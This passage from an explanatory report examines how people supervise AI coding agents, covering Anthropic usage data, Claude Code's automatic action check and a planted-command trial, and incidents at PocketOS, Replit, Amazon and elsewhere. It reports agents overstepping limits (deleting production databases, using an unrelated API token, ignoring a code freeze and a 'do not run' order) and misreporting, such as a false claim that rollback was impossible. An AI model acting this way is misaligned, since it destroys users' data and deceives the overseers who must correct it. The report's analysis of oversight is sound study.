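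The choice of repair is also harder to attribute than it appears in the table. She chose from a list the agent had drawn up, and the flight-planning experiments showed that a ready-made option can change what people consider.

### The split across 400,000 sessions

Anthropic applied this scheme to about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A Claude model read each transcript, listed the meaningful decisions, sorted them into planning and execution, and attributed each to the person or the agent. On average, people made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions and 20 per cent of the execution decisions.

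Anthropic's summary, that people decide what to build and the agent decides how, is a little too neat, because the researchers counted the choice of approach, which is a decision about how, as planning. People's 70 per cent share of planning decisions covers goals, approaches and finishing points together. Of the three, the approach is closest to route choice. If each made up a third of the planning decisions, people could set every goal but only 55 per cent of the approaches and finishing points, and their overall share would still be 70 per cent.

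The researchers also counted the actions, such as reading a file or running a command, that the agent took between one instruction from the person and the next. The average was around 10. It was about 16 in sessions where Claude made more than 80 per cent of the planning decisions, and about 8 where the user made more than 80 per cent of the execution decisions. An agent that chooses the approach therefore tends to carry out more of it before the person's next instruction. In about 2 per cent of sessions, the average was over 100 actions.

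Handing over more work was not generally associated with worse results. The model rated each user's expertise in the task, from novice to expert, and then classified how the session ended. A session was a "verified success" if the user achieved her goal and the transcript contained firm evidence of it, such as passing tests. A session was "in trouble" if it contained clear signs of failure, such as errors or repeated attempts.

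| Outcome | Novices | People with higher ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate and above) |
| Verified success in sessions that hit trouble | 4% | 15% (experts) |
| Gave up with no code written, in sessions that hit trouble | 19% | 5–7% (everyone else) |

Coding agents took about 12 actions per instruction from experts and about 5 per instruction from novices, so the people who succeeded most often also delegated the most work at a time. Expertise here means knowing the subject rather than programming. An accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert if they can state exactly which rules a script must enforce and notice when it breaks one. People in software jobs reached verified success in 30 per cent of their sessions, barely more than the 26 per cent for everyone else.

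This fits the idea that a person who understands the problem can safely leave much of the execution to a machine, because she can specify the route and recognise a wrong one. The evidence for cause and effect is weak, though. The same kind of model rated both expertise and success from the same transcript, and one sign of expertise was whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user. A user may therefore look like a novice because the session went badly. Anthropic compared sessions with the same type of work, estimated value, month and subject, which rules out some other explanations but not this one.

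The model's labels for who made each decision are hard to verify. Its labels for whether a session had changed any code matched automatic records more than 90 per cent of the time, but no such records exist for who made a decision. Anthropic acknowledges that many sessions are too long and complex for human labels to settle who decided what. It was also studying its own product, with its own model as the judge, and it has a commercial interest in showing that Claude does a lot and that customers stay in charge.

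The study's largest gap is probably that it excluded non-interactive use, in which another program calls the agent or a person gives it a single instruction and collects the result. Anthropic says this is a substantial share of activity. Somebody who writes one instruction and leaves can't choose between approaches that come up later, so people's share of planning across all use of Claude Code is likely to be below 70 per cent. The data also stop in April 2026, and several stronger models have come out since.

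### From approving each action to stepping in

Claude Code originally asked for permission before it ran a command or changed a file, which is management by consent applied to single actions. Users could switch these prompts off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and that this rose to over 40 per cent by 750 sessions.

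Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for people with around 10 sessions. Anthropic interprets the two trends together as a change in how people supervise the agent. Beginners check each action beforehand and so seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

That interpretation is reasonable, but others also fit the data. Experienced users may bring harder tasks, which need more correction however closely the user is watching. They are also unusually heavy users. The study covered people who had signed up after 19 September 2025 and was published on 18 February 2026, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. People who found the agent unreliable had probably stopped using it long before they reached that number.

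The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* puts more weight on how low both interruption rates are, since even experienced users let more than 90 per cent of turns run without interrupting. Most turns may need no correction, so a low rate isn't necessarily a fault, but it can't show whether people interrupted the right turns.

Supervision by exception also depends on how long the agent works before anyone looks. Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, which leaves little to undo. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. A programmer who checks after 45 minutes is reviewing a route the agent has already taken.

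People were less involved in tasks where the route was probably harder to choose. In agents that other companies built on Claude, Anthropic found some human involvement in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing one line, but in 67 per cent on complex ones, such as writing a compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions). Both figures are upper limits, because the model that made the estimates sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. Only 0.8 per cent of actions appeared irreversible, so people could in principle have undone nearly all of them if somebody had noticed the need.

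The agent's own pauses do part of the supervisor's job. Anthropic grouped the reasons why Claude Code stopped work and why people interrupted it:

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or tell it technical details it lacked | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much | 17% |
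| To clarify a vague request | 13% | They had enough help to carry on alone | 7% |
| To ask for passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | They changed the requirements | 5% |

Claude Code most often stopped to let a person choose the route. Permission prompts rarely offer that choice. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often as it did on the simplest tasks.

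An agent pauses like this only if it recognises that there is a choice to make. In the shop example, it asked which repair to use because it had thought of two, but it did not ask whether one test basket was enough. Anthropic warns that Claude may be stopping at the wrong moments or asking unnecessary questions.

### An automatic check replaces the prompts

By 2026 permission prompts had largely become a formality. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93 per cent of them, and by August the figure was 97 per cent. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that users started a quarter of interactive sessions in a mode that skipped the prompts entirely.

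On 14 August the company made an automatic check the default for new sessions on most of its individual and team plans. In October it announced that it would extend the check to most Claude apps. As Anthropic described the design, each action goes through up to three stages:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, go ahead.
2. Edits to files inside the project go ahead too, because developers can review them later in the project's version history.
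3. A separate model examines everything else, including most commands, and decides whether to allow it.

The separate model checks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. It receives the user's instructions and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive justification can't affect its decision. If it blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking a person.

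To compare the automatic check with human review, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers thought they were in a coding study and knew they were being evaluated, but not what was being measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. The automatic check then judged the same commands.

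The testers refused 143 of the commands, or 13.6 per cent. The check blocked 937, or 89 per cent. Anthropic's figures for the cases where they disagreed make it possible to fill in the rest:

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Keeping both safeguards adds little protection over the check alone. If a tester had reviewed every command that the check let through, the two together would have stopped 943 dangerous commands instead of 937. The tester would have caught only 6 of the 116 that the check missed, despite all the interruptions.

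The testers also refused a smaller share of the dangerous commands as a session went on, falling from about 17 per cent early on to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed level.

The testers worked in an environment set up for the study and had no project of their own to lose, so the 13.6 per cent figure may understate how well a programmer would do when looking after her employer's customer database. The commands also favoured the check, which exists to stop obviously dangerous actions. Even so, these objections would not easily account for a difference of 75 percentage points.

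Records of real use show a difference in the same direction. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. A seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions where people approved actions by hand, and in 2.4 per cent of those with the automatic check. This comparison is weaker than the trial because it covers only flagged sessions and users chose which mode to work in, but it does involve people's own projects.

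The check misses more when the agent goes too far while trying to help. In an earlier Anthropic test on 52 real actions of this kind from inside the company, the check let 17 per cent through. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses, the check identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up some work hasn't agreed to every drastic way of doing it.

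Anthropic concedes that the automatic check is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action, and it still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. Its own trial suggests that this advice will work only if there are few prompts, because someone who has already approved fifty that morning is unlikely to review the next one carefully.

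### The plans that users reject

The same announcement has a figure more relevant to route choice. Users rejected 39 per cent of the whole plans Claude presented for approval, compared with 3 per cent of single actions. Anthropic takes this as evidence that people examine plans more closely.

Programmers probably read an agent's plan more carefully than its prompts to approve individual edits, because a plan comes up less often, covers more, and is in ordinary language. A programmer who would approve forty edits without thinking may well stop at a sentence proposing to delete a second tax calculation. If she remembers that orders from abroad need it, she can object before the agent changes anything.

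But a rejection rate doesn't show whether people reject the right plans. The 39 per cent they rejected may include sound plans whose users had changed their minds or wanted an extra feature, and the 61 per cent they accepted may include bad ones. The trial with planted commands was necessary because, on its own, the 3 per cent rejection rate for commands could have meant that nearly every command was safe.

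Anthropic reports no equivalent trial for plans, though one would not be hard to design. Researchers could give programmers a familiar project and a plausible plan with one serious flaw, such as a deletion that breaks foreign orders, and count how many notice it. They could vary whether the agent offered one plan or several, and how many plans each person had already approved. Even some experts would probably miss the flaw, given that some pilots accepted Hanover as a diversion airport without thinking about the traffic.

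The August figures therefore support letting a machine check execution. They do not show how well people review plans, and they do not support having a machine do it instead. The automatic check was not built to review plans, and every action in a bad plan can be harmless by its standards. For example, deleting the second tax call is an ordinary edit inside the project, so it would pass at the second stage without the separate model examining it.

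The check can even leave more of the route to the agent. When it blocks a command, the agent often picks another approach without consulting anyone, which resembles the emergency fallback of a Level 4 car. The new approach is usually safer, according to Anthropic, but the person who agreed to the original plan may not know that the agent has left it.

### Whether people understand what the agent did

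Reviewing a plan or finished work requires some understanding of it. In spring 2025, Chen and colleagues ran one of the few experiments comparing how well people understand an agent and a copilot. They recruited 20 students who regularly used GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, and had never used an agent. Each student worked for 40 minutes with Copilot and 40 minutes with OpenHands, an agent, on tasks of the same type, such as fixing a bug in a large existing program.

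Participants got 60 per cent of the tasks right with the agent and 25 per cent with Copilot. When they succeeded, they spent 12.5 minutes of their time with the agent and 25.1 minutes with Copilot, though the total time was similar once the agent's working time was included. They also found the agent less tiring to use.

However, 11 of the 20 said they understood Copilot's output better than the agent's. The result fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07), but the participants' comments are consistent with it. One said that the agent's work "seemed kind of hidden". Another had to ask whether the agent had deleted most of the functions in a file, and why. A third complained to the agent about getting ten files with more than a thousand lines each. Most would have preferred to keep using Copilot, even though they solved fewer problems with it.

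Three of the four researchers had ties to All Hands AI, the company behind OpenHands, so the study was independent of Anthropic but not of the agent's maker. Those ties are a reason for some caution about the success rates, but they make the finding about understanding more believable because it was unfavourable to the company. Agents have improved a great deal since the study, and experienced users may follow their work better than these beginners did.

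Better results can easily come with poorer understanding. A programmer who writes a fix line by line learns how the program works, just as the pilots who drew their own routes past the storm had to look at the narrow gap. One participant said that Copilot's bad code and errors helped them understand the changes. An agent that fixes its own errors saves the programmer time, but she doesn't learn from those errors, and she may need that understanding to judge the next plan.

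Even before agents, programmers using code completion spent 22.4 per cent of their time verifying suggestions, according to a study by Mozannar and colleagues that Chen and colleagues cite. Chen and colleagues suspect that agents have increased this burden, though they couldn't measure it in their experiment.

### Research that Claude leads

A company that builds AI models can also hand over research decisions, such as which experiment to run next. In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development work, as Soni (2026) reported for Reuters in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. That was the figure for August, up from 1 per cent in March. The estimate used a scale from Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks AI. Anthropic said that AI collaborated with people on more than 90 per cent of the research, and that Claude was not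 fully autonomous in any part of the work measured.

The 26 per cent is a share of a company's work, so it is not directly comparable with the 30 per cent of planning decisions that Claude made in ordinary coding sessions. Claude could count as leading a project if it organised and carried out most of it, even if a person chose the question. The estimate also relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

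AI is clearly good at following a research plan that someone else has chosen. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, a test in which a model has to reproduce the results of a published paper from its code and data. The human researchers have already chosen the question and the method. AI systems succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and had practically mastered the test fifteen months later.

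There is less evidence about choosing the route. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that, in an internal experiment, Claude proposed the next step at difficult points in real research sessions, scoring 51 per cent in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. The article first describes this as a test of whether Claude could pick a better step than a human researcher, then as a measure of how often it matched the human's judgement. The rise would be much more impressive on the first reading, because a program that only matches people's choices can't improve on them.

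METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had unusually close access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff spent 11 weeks on the work and interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI assistance.

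The estimated pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the analysis. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. The assessment is good reason to believe AI is speeding up the work, but it does not separate faster execution from better choices of what to work on. A team whose agents run experiments twice as fast could speed up this much with people still choosing every experiment.

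Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time in August. An automatic system screened every action before it ran and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000 that month. This checks execution on a scale that no human staff could match, but an agent can spend a week on an unpromising experiment without taking any action that such a system would block.

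In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations and let them monitor figures like these. The evaluators could sample the projects that Claude led and find out who chose the question, who chose the method, and whether anyone turned down a proposal.

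## Coding agents that found their own way round an obstacle

A person who approves a coding agent's plan can't know what will go wrong when the agent carries it out. If a password fails or a script doesn't run, the agent has to stop, ask or try another approach. In three well-known incidents between July 2025 and April 2026, an agent reportedly made a destructive change that nobody had asked for. In a fourth, in September 2026, the approach was reasonable but the agent carried it out badly.

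### PocketOS and the key in an unrelated file

PocketOS is a small company whose software car rental firms use for bookings, payments and keeping track of vehicles. On Friday 24 April 2026 it was using Cursor, a coding tool, with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The agent had a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system where programmers test changes. The company's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, described what it did next:

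1. It ran into a credential mismatch, a problem with the login details it was using.
2. It set out to fix this by deleting a volume, a virtual disk that PocketOS rented from the hosting company Railway.
3. It searched for an API token, a string of characters that gives software access to a service, and found one in a file that had nothing to do with the task.
4. It used the token to send Railway a single deletion command.

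The volume held the production database, which customers relied on. Nine seconds later the database was gone, and apparently its backups were too.

At the second step, the agent decided to fix the login problem by deleting a disk, a drastic choice when it could have reported the problem and asked for the right details. The third step matters as much, because the agent had no key for the deletion and used one that Crane had created for adding and removing web addresses. He didn't know that this key could also delete data. Crane doesn't say in his post whether he had set Cursor to ask before running commands.

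On Saturday morning, the rental firms had no record of the customers who arrived to collect their cars. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. The newest backup he could restore was three months old, and 30 hours after the deletion Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the more recent data.

On 27 April, Crane posted that Railway's chief executive had told him the data was back, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) described the recovery as apparently complete. Some summaries still list the data as lost, including OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, an AI-generated entry in an incident monitor. They probably rely on Crane's first post, which he wrote before the recovery.

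Crane and Railway disagree about whether customers could limit a token's access. Crane wrote that every Railway token could do everything and that customers had been asking for narrower ones for years. Abdelwahab, in Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, replies that customers could already limit a token to one workspace or project. He concedes that the token creation process didn't make this choice obvious and that the easiest path gave too much access. Narrower tokens offer little protection if customers can't easily find them, so this concession supports most of Crane's complaint.

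They also disagree about the backups. Crane quoted Railway's documentation, according to which wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Abdelwahab says that Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site, and that the deletion command made the ordinary backups look unavailable on the customer's screen. A Railway spokeswoman told Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, that much of the delay arose because a support engineer thought somebody else was already handling the case. The data had survived, but for a weekend the customer had no way of knowing.

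Other people blamed Crane for giving the agent too much access. Information Age reported his answer, "Didn't give it access, it found it". Nobody had given the agent that key, but it could read the file containing it, which was enough to let it use the key. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about their part in the deletion.

### What an agent's confession can show

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. It replied that it had guessed instead of checking and had broken every principle it had been given. He called the reply a written confession, and many headlines also used the word "confession". Futurism cautioned that his account relied heavily on the AI's own diagnosis.

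A language model produces text that fits the conversation so far. When an angry user asks it to explain a disaster, an apology listing its faults fits very well, whether or not those faults led to the deletion. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* makes a similar point, and adds that studies have found agents writing what will please the user. Railway could check the deletion command against its own records, but nobody can check the agent's statement "I guessed" that way. Text the model generated before the deletion would be better evidence, but Crane published only what it wrote afterwards.

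The reply is also doubtful because the wording of the rule it quotes doesn't cover the deletion. The rule forbids running "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asks for them. Git is a program that keeps the history of a project's files, but the agent had deleted a disk through a hosting company's API, though the rule's purpose surely covers that too. Crane drew the useful lesson that such rules are only advice to the model, and that the systems the agent uses have to enforce them.

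### Replit and the freeze that nothing enforced

Replit's agent builds and runs software from a user's description. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a technology entrepreneur, was trying it out and had declared a "code and action freeze", meaning nothing was to change without his approval. Fortune reported that the agent still deleted a live database containing records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

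We can't be sure what obstacle the agent met, because the only description comes from the agent itself, which wrote that it panicked when its database queries came back empty. It is much clearer that Lemkin had chosen a freeze, which is a strategic decision to do nothing for the time being, and that the agent decided to act instead.

The agent could do this because the freeze was only an instruction and the connection to the live database was still open. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged that an agent working in development had deleted production data, and wrote that this "should never be possible".

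Lemkin recovered the data by rolling back the database, although the agent had told him that a rollback wouldn't work. If he had believed it, he might have given up on records that he could restore. He later told Fortune that the agent was wrong when it said it had deleted the database, and that he should have challenged it. His remark leaves some doubt about how much was deleted, though Masad never disputed that the agent had deleted data.

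The agent's false answer about the rollback is another reason to be careful with confessions. In the same conversation, the agent called the deletion a catastrophic failure on its part and misinformed its user about what they most needed to know. An agent's report of damage is a useful warning, but the person who receives it should check the database and the recovery tools directly.

### Kiro and the two accounts of an outage

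In mid-December 2025, Cost Explorer, which shows Amazon Web Services (AWS) customers what they are spending, went down for about 13 hours in one region of mainland China, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026). The Financial Times, citing unnamed Amazon employees, reported in February that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make some changes. According to Reuters' summary of the story, Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment".

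Amazon published a correction, which GeekWire called "unusually pointed". The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* gives details of the newspaper's side of the dispute, and PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool* gives details of Amazon's.

| | Financial Times, as other outlets report it | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
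| Cause | Engineers let AI tools make changes without oversight | User error: someone had configured a role's access wrongly |
| Role of AI | Kiro chose to delete and recreate the environment | The same could happen with any developer tool, or by hand |
| Permissions | Operator-level, with no mandatory peer review | By default Kiro asks before every action, and users set what it may do |
| Extent | At least two outages | One service in one of 39 regions, with no inquiries from customers; the claim of a second is "entirely false" |

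In its statement, Amazon discusses what caused the outage but neither confirms nor denies that Kiro deleted the environment. The two sides mean different things by "cause", as the inspector and the judge did after the Erebus crash. A wrongly configured role explains why the agent was able to delete a live environment but not why it chose deletion over a smaller repair, so both accounts could be largely true.

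The choice may have been less strange than it sounds. Adversa AI's *Nine AI coding agent incidents that ended with deleted data*, a review by a company that sells security controls for agents, notes that human engineers regularly delete and recreate environments. They keep templates for rebuilding them, and starting afresh can be quicker than finding a fault. This is often the best repair on a test system, but on a live service it leaves customers without the service until the rebuild is finished.

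The reports also conflict on whether a safeguard existed. Adversa AI writes that changes to live systems normally needed two people's approval, but that Kiro inherited an engineer's unusually broad permissions and so never triggered the requirement. An engineer was watching but understood what was about to happen too late to stop it. The Decoder reports that peer review became mandatory only afterwards, and Amazon confirms that it added this requirement for production access. This suggests that one engineer, or an agent with that engineer's permissions, had been able to change the service alone. Engineers restored the service from backups and templates.

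### The 48,000 files

In September 2026, a developer on Windows asked Claude Code to update a mirror (a second copy) of his project. An existing script couldn't update the copy in place, so the agent wrote its own script to delete the old copy first (Antipov, 2026, *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*). This small change of approach was sound, because the old copy was meant to be replaced.

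The copy contained 614 junctions, Windows links that look like ordinary folders but lead elsewhere on the disk. The script followed them into the original project and deleted what it found. It removed 55,550 files in 103 seconds. Of these, 7,332 belonged to the old copy, and the developer believes the other 48,218 were his working files. The script also damaged the local Git history, and he had no current copy elsewhere. The agent then alerted him that it had broken something.

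The developer's account is the only evidence. TechRadar wrote that the agent had "allegedly" deleted the files and noted that he had since removed his Reddit post. Antipov writes that nobody has independently confirmed the loss. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* reports that the agent had completed most of its other jobs that day successfully, and that Reddit users criticised the developer for having no remote backup.

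If he had asked to see the plan first, he would have read something like "delete the old copy, then make a new one" and had every reason to approve it, because the error was in how the script handled links. Plan approval would have been much more likely to work at PocketOS, because most programmers would question a plan to delete a disk in order to fix a login.

Adversa AI found that errors in execution were the largest group among its nine incidents. In one of them, an agent was meant to clear a temporary folder inside a project on drive D, but the path contained spaces and the agent left out the quotation marks. Windows read only the beginning of the path, and the agent wiped the whole drive. Headlines about agents "going rogue" fit such cases badly, because the agent was trying to do what the user wanted and caused the damage by mistake.

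### Poor judgement or a system with no way back

One obvious explanation for the deletion at PocketOS is that the agent judged badly. It guessed at a repair, used a key meant for something else, and didn't check what was on the disk. The other is that the system around the agent was at fault, because a key for managing web addresses could delete a database, the command took effect at once, and the backups appeared to be deleted too.

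Abdelwahab's account supports both. He writes that the agent wasn't told to delete anything and treated deletion as a reasonable step towards fixing something unrelated. He also explains that Railway's dashboard already delayed the same deletion by 48 hours, but the agent used an older route into the system that had no delay. If the agent had lacked the key, or if the delay had applied everywhere, the same bad judgement would have done PocketOS very little harm.

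Railway's API had always carried out any command that came with a valid key. This worked well enough for ordinary deployment scripts, which use the keys people give them and run the commands people wrote. An agent can search the disk for a key and write its own commands, so a weakness that had mattered little for years became dangerous without any change to the API. The API's design was therefore only part of the cause of the incident.

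Better judgement mostly reduces how often an agent makes a bad choice, while better design reduces the damage. In an invented example, an agent destroys live data once in 100,000 tasks, and rebuilding the data takes 1,000 hours, so the average time lost is 36 seconds per task. Halving the error rate reduces this to 18 seconds. A delay that lets people restore the data in 10 hours reduces it to about a third of a second, even if the agent never improves. A hundredfold cut in the damage from a mistake is a realistic aim for deleted data, but a hundredfold improvement in judgement is much harder to achieve or verify.

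Better judgement is still necessary for actions that can't be undone. A company can restore a deleted table, but it can't recall customer records that an agent has sent to a stranger. Even successful recovery doesn't reverse the disruption that came before it, as the rental firms found on that Saturday.

Reversing an action also depends on someone noticing it soon enough. PocketOS's customers noticed by the next morning because they needed the bookings. If an agent deleted an archive on a Friday afternoon and nobody opened it until Monday, a 48-hour delay would have run out.

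People make the same mistakes. Late one evening in January 2017, an engineer at GitLab, which stores other firms' code, was trying to repair a standby database when he ran a deletion command on the wrong server and removed most of the live database. Several of GitLab's backup methods were not working, and the company lost about six hours of data. The engineer thought he was deleting something expendable. The PocketOS agent's explanation described a similar assumption, that its deletion would affect only staging.

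Adversa AI argues that competent engineers also make most of the errors on its list, but that an engineer types one command and watches the result, while an agent can issue dozens a minute without checking. This is true of some cases but not of agents in general. Nor is it generally true that an agent which makes a mistake tends to keep going, as Abdelwahab remarks. The agent in the September case stopped and raised the alarm after doing the damage. According to Adversa AI, so did one that emptied a live database on a developer's low-stakes test project in July 2026.

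### No rate per task

Nobody has a reliable figure for how often agents do this. Chandler cites the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research group, which counted 698 cases between October 2025 and March 2026 in which an AI took covert, deceptive or unrequested actions. These cases include much more than deleted data, and a count of incidents can't give a rate without the number of tasks agents completed in the same months.

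The incident databases draw mainly on press reports, which can't give a rate of such incidents for coding agents, just as they couldn't for drivers following satnavs. Comparing agents with people would also require knowing how many databases engineers delete per thousand similar repairs, and that figure doesn't exist either.

The reports do show that newer models haven't ended the problem. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup* describes another case, in which the agent deleted a user's home directory after mistaking it for a temporary backup. But more people were using agents for longer tasks by then, so incidents could have kept occurring steadily even if the failure rate was falling. Adversa AI warns that a lower rate could make people less careful, and so less prepared for the failures that remain. That's plausible, though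 the company has a commercial interest in the warning because it sells a product for those failures.

### Remedies, and who chooses afterwards

Most of the changes that followed these incidents still let the agent choose its route but limited the harm a bad choice could do. Alexey Grigorev, who runs the online course site DataTalks.Club, made typical changes after losing the site's production database in March 2026, when a Claude Code agent was trying to remove duplicates it had created by mistake. AWS restored his data within 24 hours. Chandler reports that none of Grigorev's precautions changed the agent.

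| Remedy | Adopted by | Who chooses the route afterwards? |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower keys | Railway already offered them and is reviewing how customers pick one | The agent, among fewer options |
| A 48-hour delay on every deletion | Railway | The agent, but people can undo a deletion |
| Separate test and live databases | Replit | The agent, away from live data |
| More backups, with daily test restores | Grigorev | The agent |
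| Protection against deletion | Grigorev | A person, if only a person can lift the protection |
| Peer review for access to live systems | Amazon | A person, if the reviewer sees the proposed change |
| A planning-only mode | Replit | A person |

Giving agents keys with narrower permissions removes the worst options in advance, as Waymo did by ruling out faster roads when floods were likely. It also protects against execution errors, because a badly written script can't delete data that its key doesn't give it access to. But Abdelwahab goes too far when he says that a fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue. An agent can still choose the wrong tool or use a tool on the wrong database.

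Railway's delay has a practical advantage over the confirmation steps that Crane demanded, such as typing the volume's name or approving the deletion by text message. Scripts that automatically delete volumes every night can't answer a text message, but they work as before if the deletion takes effect two days later. But a confirmation step would give more of the choice back to a person. That person might even pay attention to it, because deleting a live disk is rarer than the routine actions that people approve almost without looking at the prompt.

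A planning-only mode gives the choice of route back to the developer only if software enforces it. In December 2025 a developer using Cursor's Plan Mode, which was meant to stop the agent from acting, told it "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING". According to Adversa AI, the agent acknowledged the instruction and then deleted about 70 files, and a member of Cursor's team confirmed a critical bug. The mode and the explicit order protected the developer no better than the freeze had protected Lemkin.

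Such a mode also ends when the work starts, and the agents at PocketOS and Amazon reportedly changed course after that. The remedy that best fits these cases is for the agent to stop when its plan fails, report the obstacle, list the ways round it and wait. None of the companies involved has announced this as a general rule. Claude Code's automatic check comes close, because it brings a person back in after repeated blocks, but it doesn't do so if the agent's first alternative gets through.

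Agents that stopped at every obstacle would be nearly useless, since tests often fail and files are often missing. A workable rule would let an agent try another approach as long as it stayed within the task, used only the access it had been given for that task, and could undo the result. At PocketOS, this rule would have stopped the agent twice before the database was lost, first when it took a key from an unrelated file and again when it was about to delete the disk.

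## What research shows about people supervising automated decisions

Requiring a coding agent to stop and ask is useful only if the person answering can tell a good route from a bad one. Researchers studied how well people supervise machines long before coding agents existed, first in process plants and later in cockpits and air traffic control.

### The work that automation leaves to people

In *Ironies of Automation*, a classic paper mainly about industrial plants, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) observed that designers who consider operators unreliable automate as much of the work as they can and leave the operators the tasks they don't know how to automate. The operators must then watch the automatic system and take over when it can't cope.

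Taking over is hard because the operator is out of practice just when the plant is behaving strangely. An experienced operator can move a process to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, but after months of watching she may overshoot and correct repeatedly, unsure whether the plant or her last action is to blame. Her knowledge of the plant also fades, because people recall best what they use often. She also lacks a picture of the plant's current state. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but an operator responding to an alarm doesn't have that time.

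Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even highly motivated people can't keep their visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Making operators log the readings helps little, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. The evidence from cars is less consistent. In *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) report that some studies found drivers looked away from the road much more with partial automation on, and some found that their mental workload was much the same as in manual driving.

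Bainbridge's most important point for route choice concerns decisions that a computer makes faster than a person can, using more factors. Nobody can check such decisions as they happen, so the supervisor can judge only whether the result looks acceptable. If the company bought the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, it is unclear why the supervisor's judgement should prevail. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". An airline dispatcher looking at a proposed route is in roughly this position, because she can't repeat the program's search.

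Bainbridge suggested that where people have to check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should use methods and work at a speed they can follow, even if other methods would be more efficient. She also wanted operators to control the plant by hand for a short time each shift, or to practise on simulators. Operators of the most reliable systems might need the most training, because they get the least practice.

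Her paper supports its argument with other people's studies rather than a test of its own. Parts of it apply less to routes than to chemical reactions, because a dispatcher with a doubtful route usually has minutes or hours to think. But extra time doesn't solve the problem of checking a decision without the information or computing power used to make it.

### Describing the problem or giving the answer

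A computer can help by describing a situation or by recommending what to do about it. In 2001 Sarter and Schroeder compared these two kinds of help for pilots dealing with ice on aircraft. Ice can make either the wing or the tailplane stall. A pilot normally pushes the nose down to recover from a wing stall but pulls back to recover from a tailplane stall, so she needs to know which one she has.

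Twenty-seven commercial pilots each flew 20 approaches in a moving simulator. Eight approaches had wing ice, eight had tailplane ice and four had no ice. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display showing where the ice was, and nine had a command display telling them how to respond. The aids were right 70 per cent of the time.

Both displays helped pilots when accurate and were worse than no aid when inaccurate. In one comparison, pilots stalled 30 per cent of the time without an aid, 18 per cent with accurate information and 89 per cent with inaccurate information. Wrong information did the most harm when it came as a command and when the type of icing was unfamiliar. A pilot who reads that there is ice on the tail still has to work out a response, which probably gives her a chance to notice an inconsistency.

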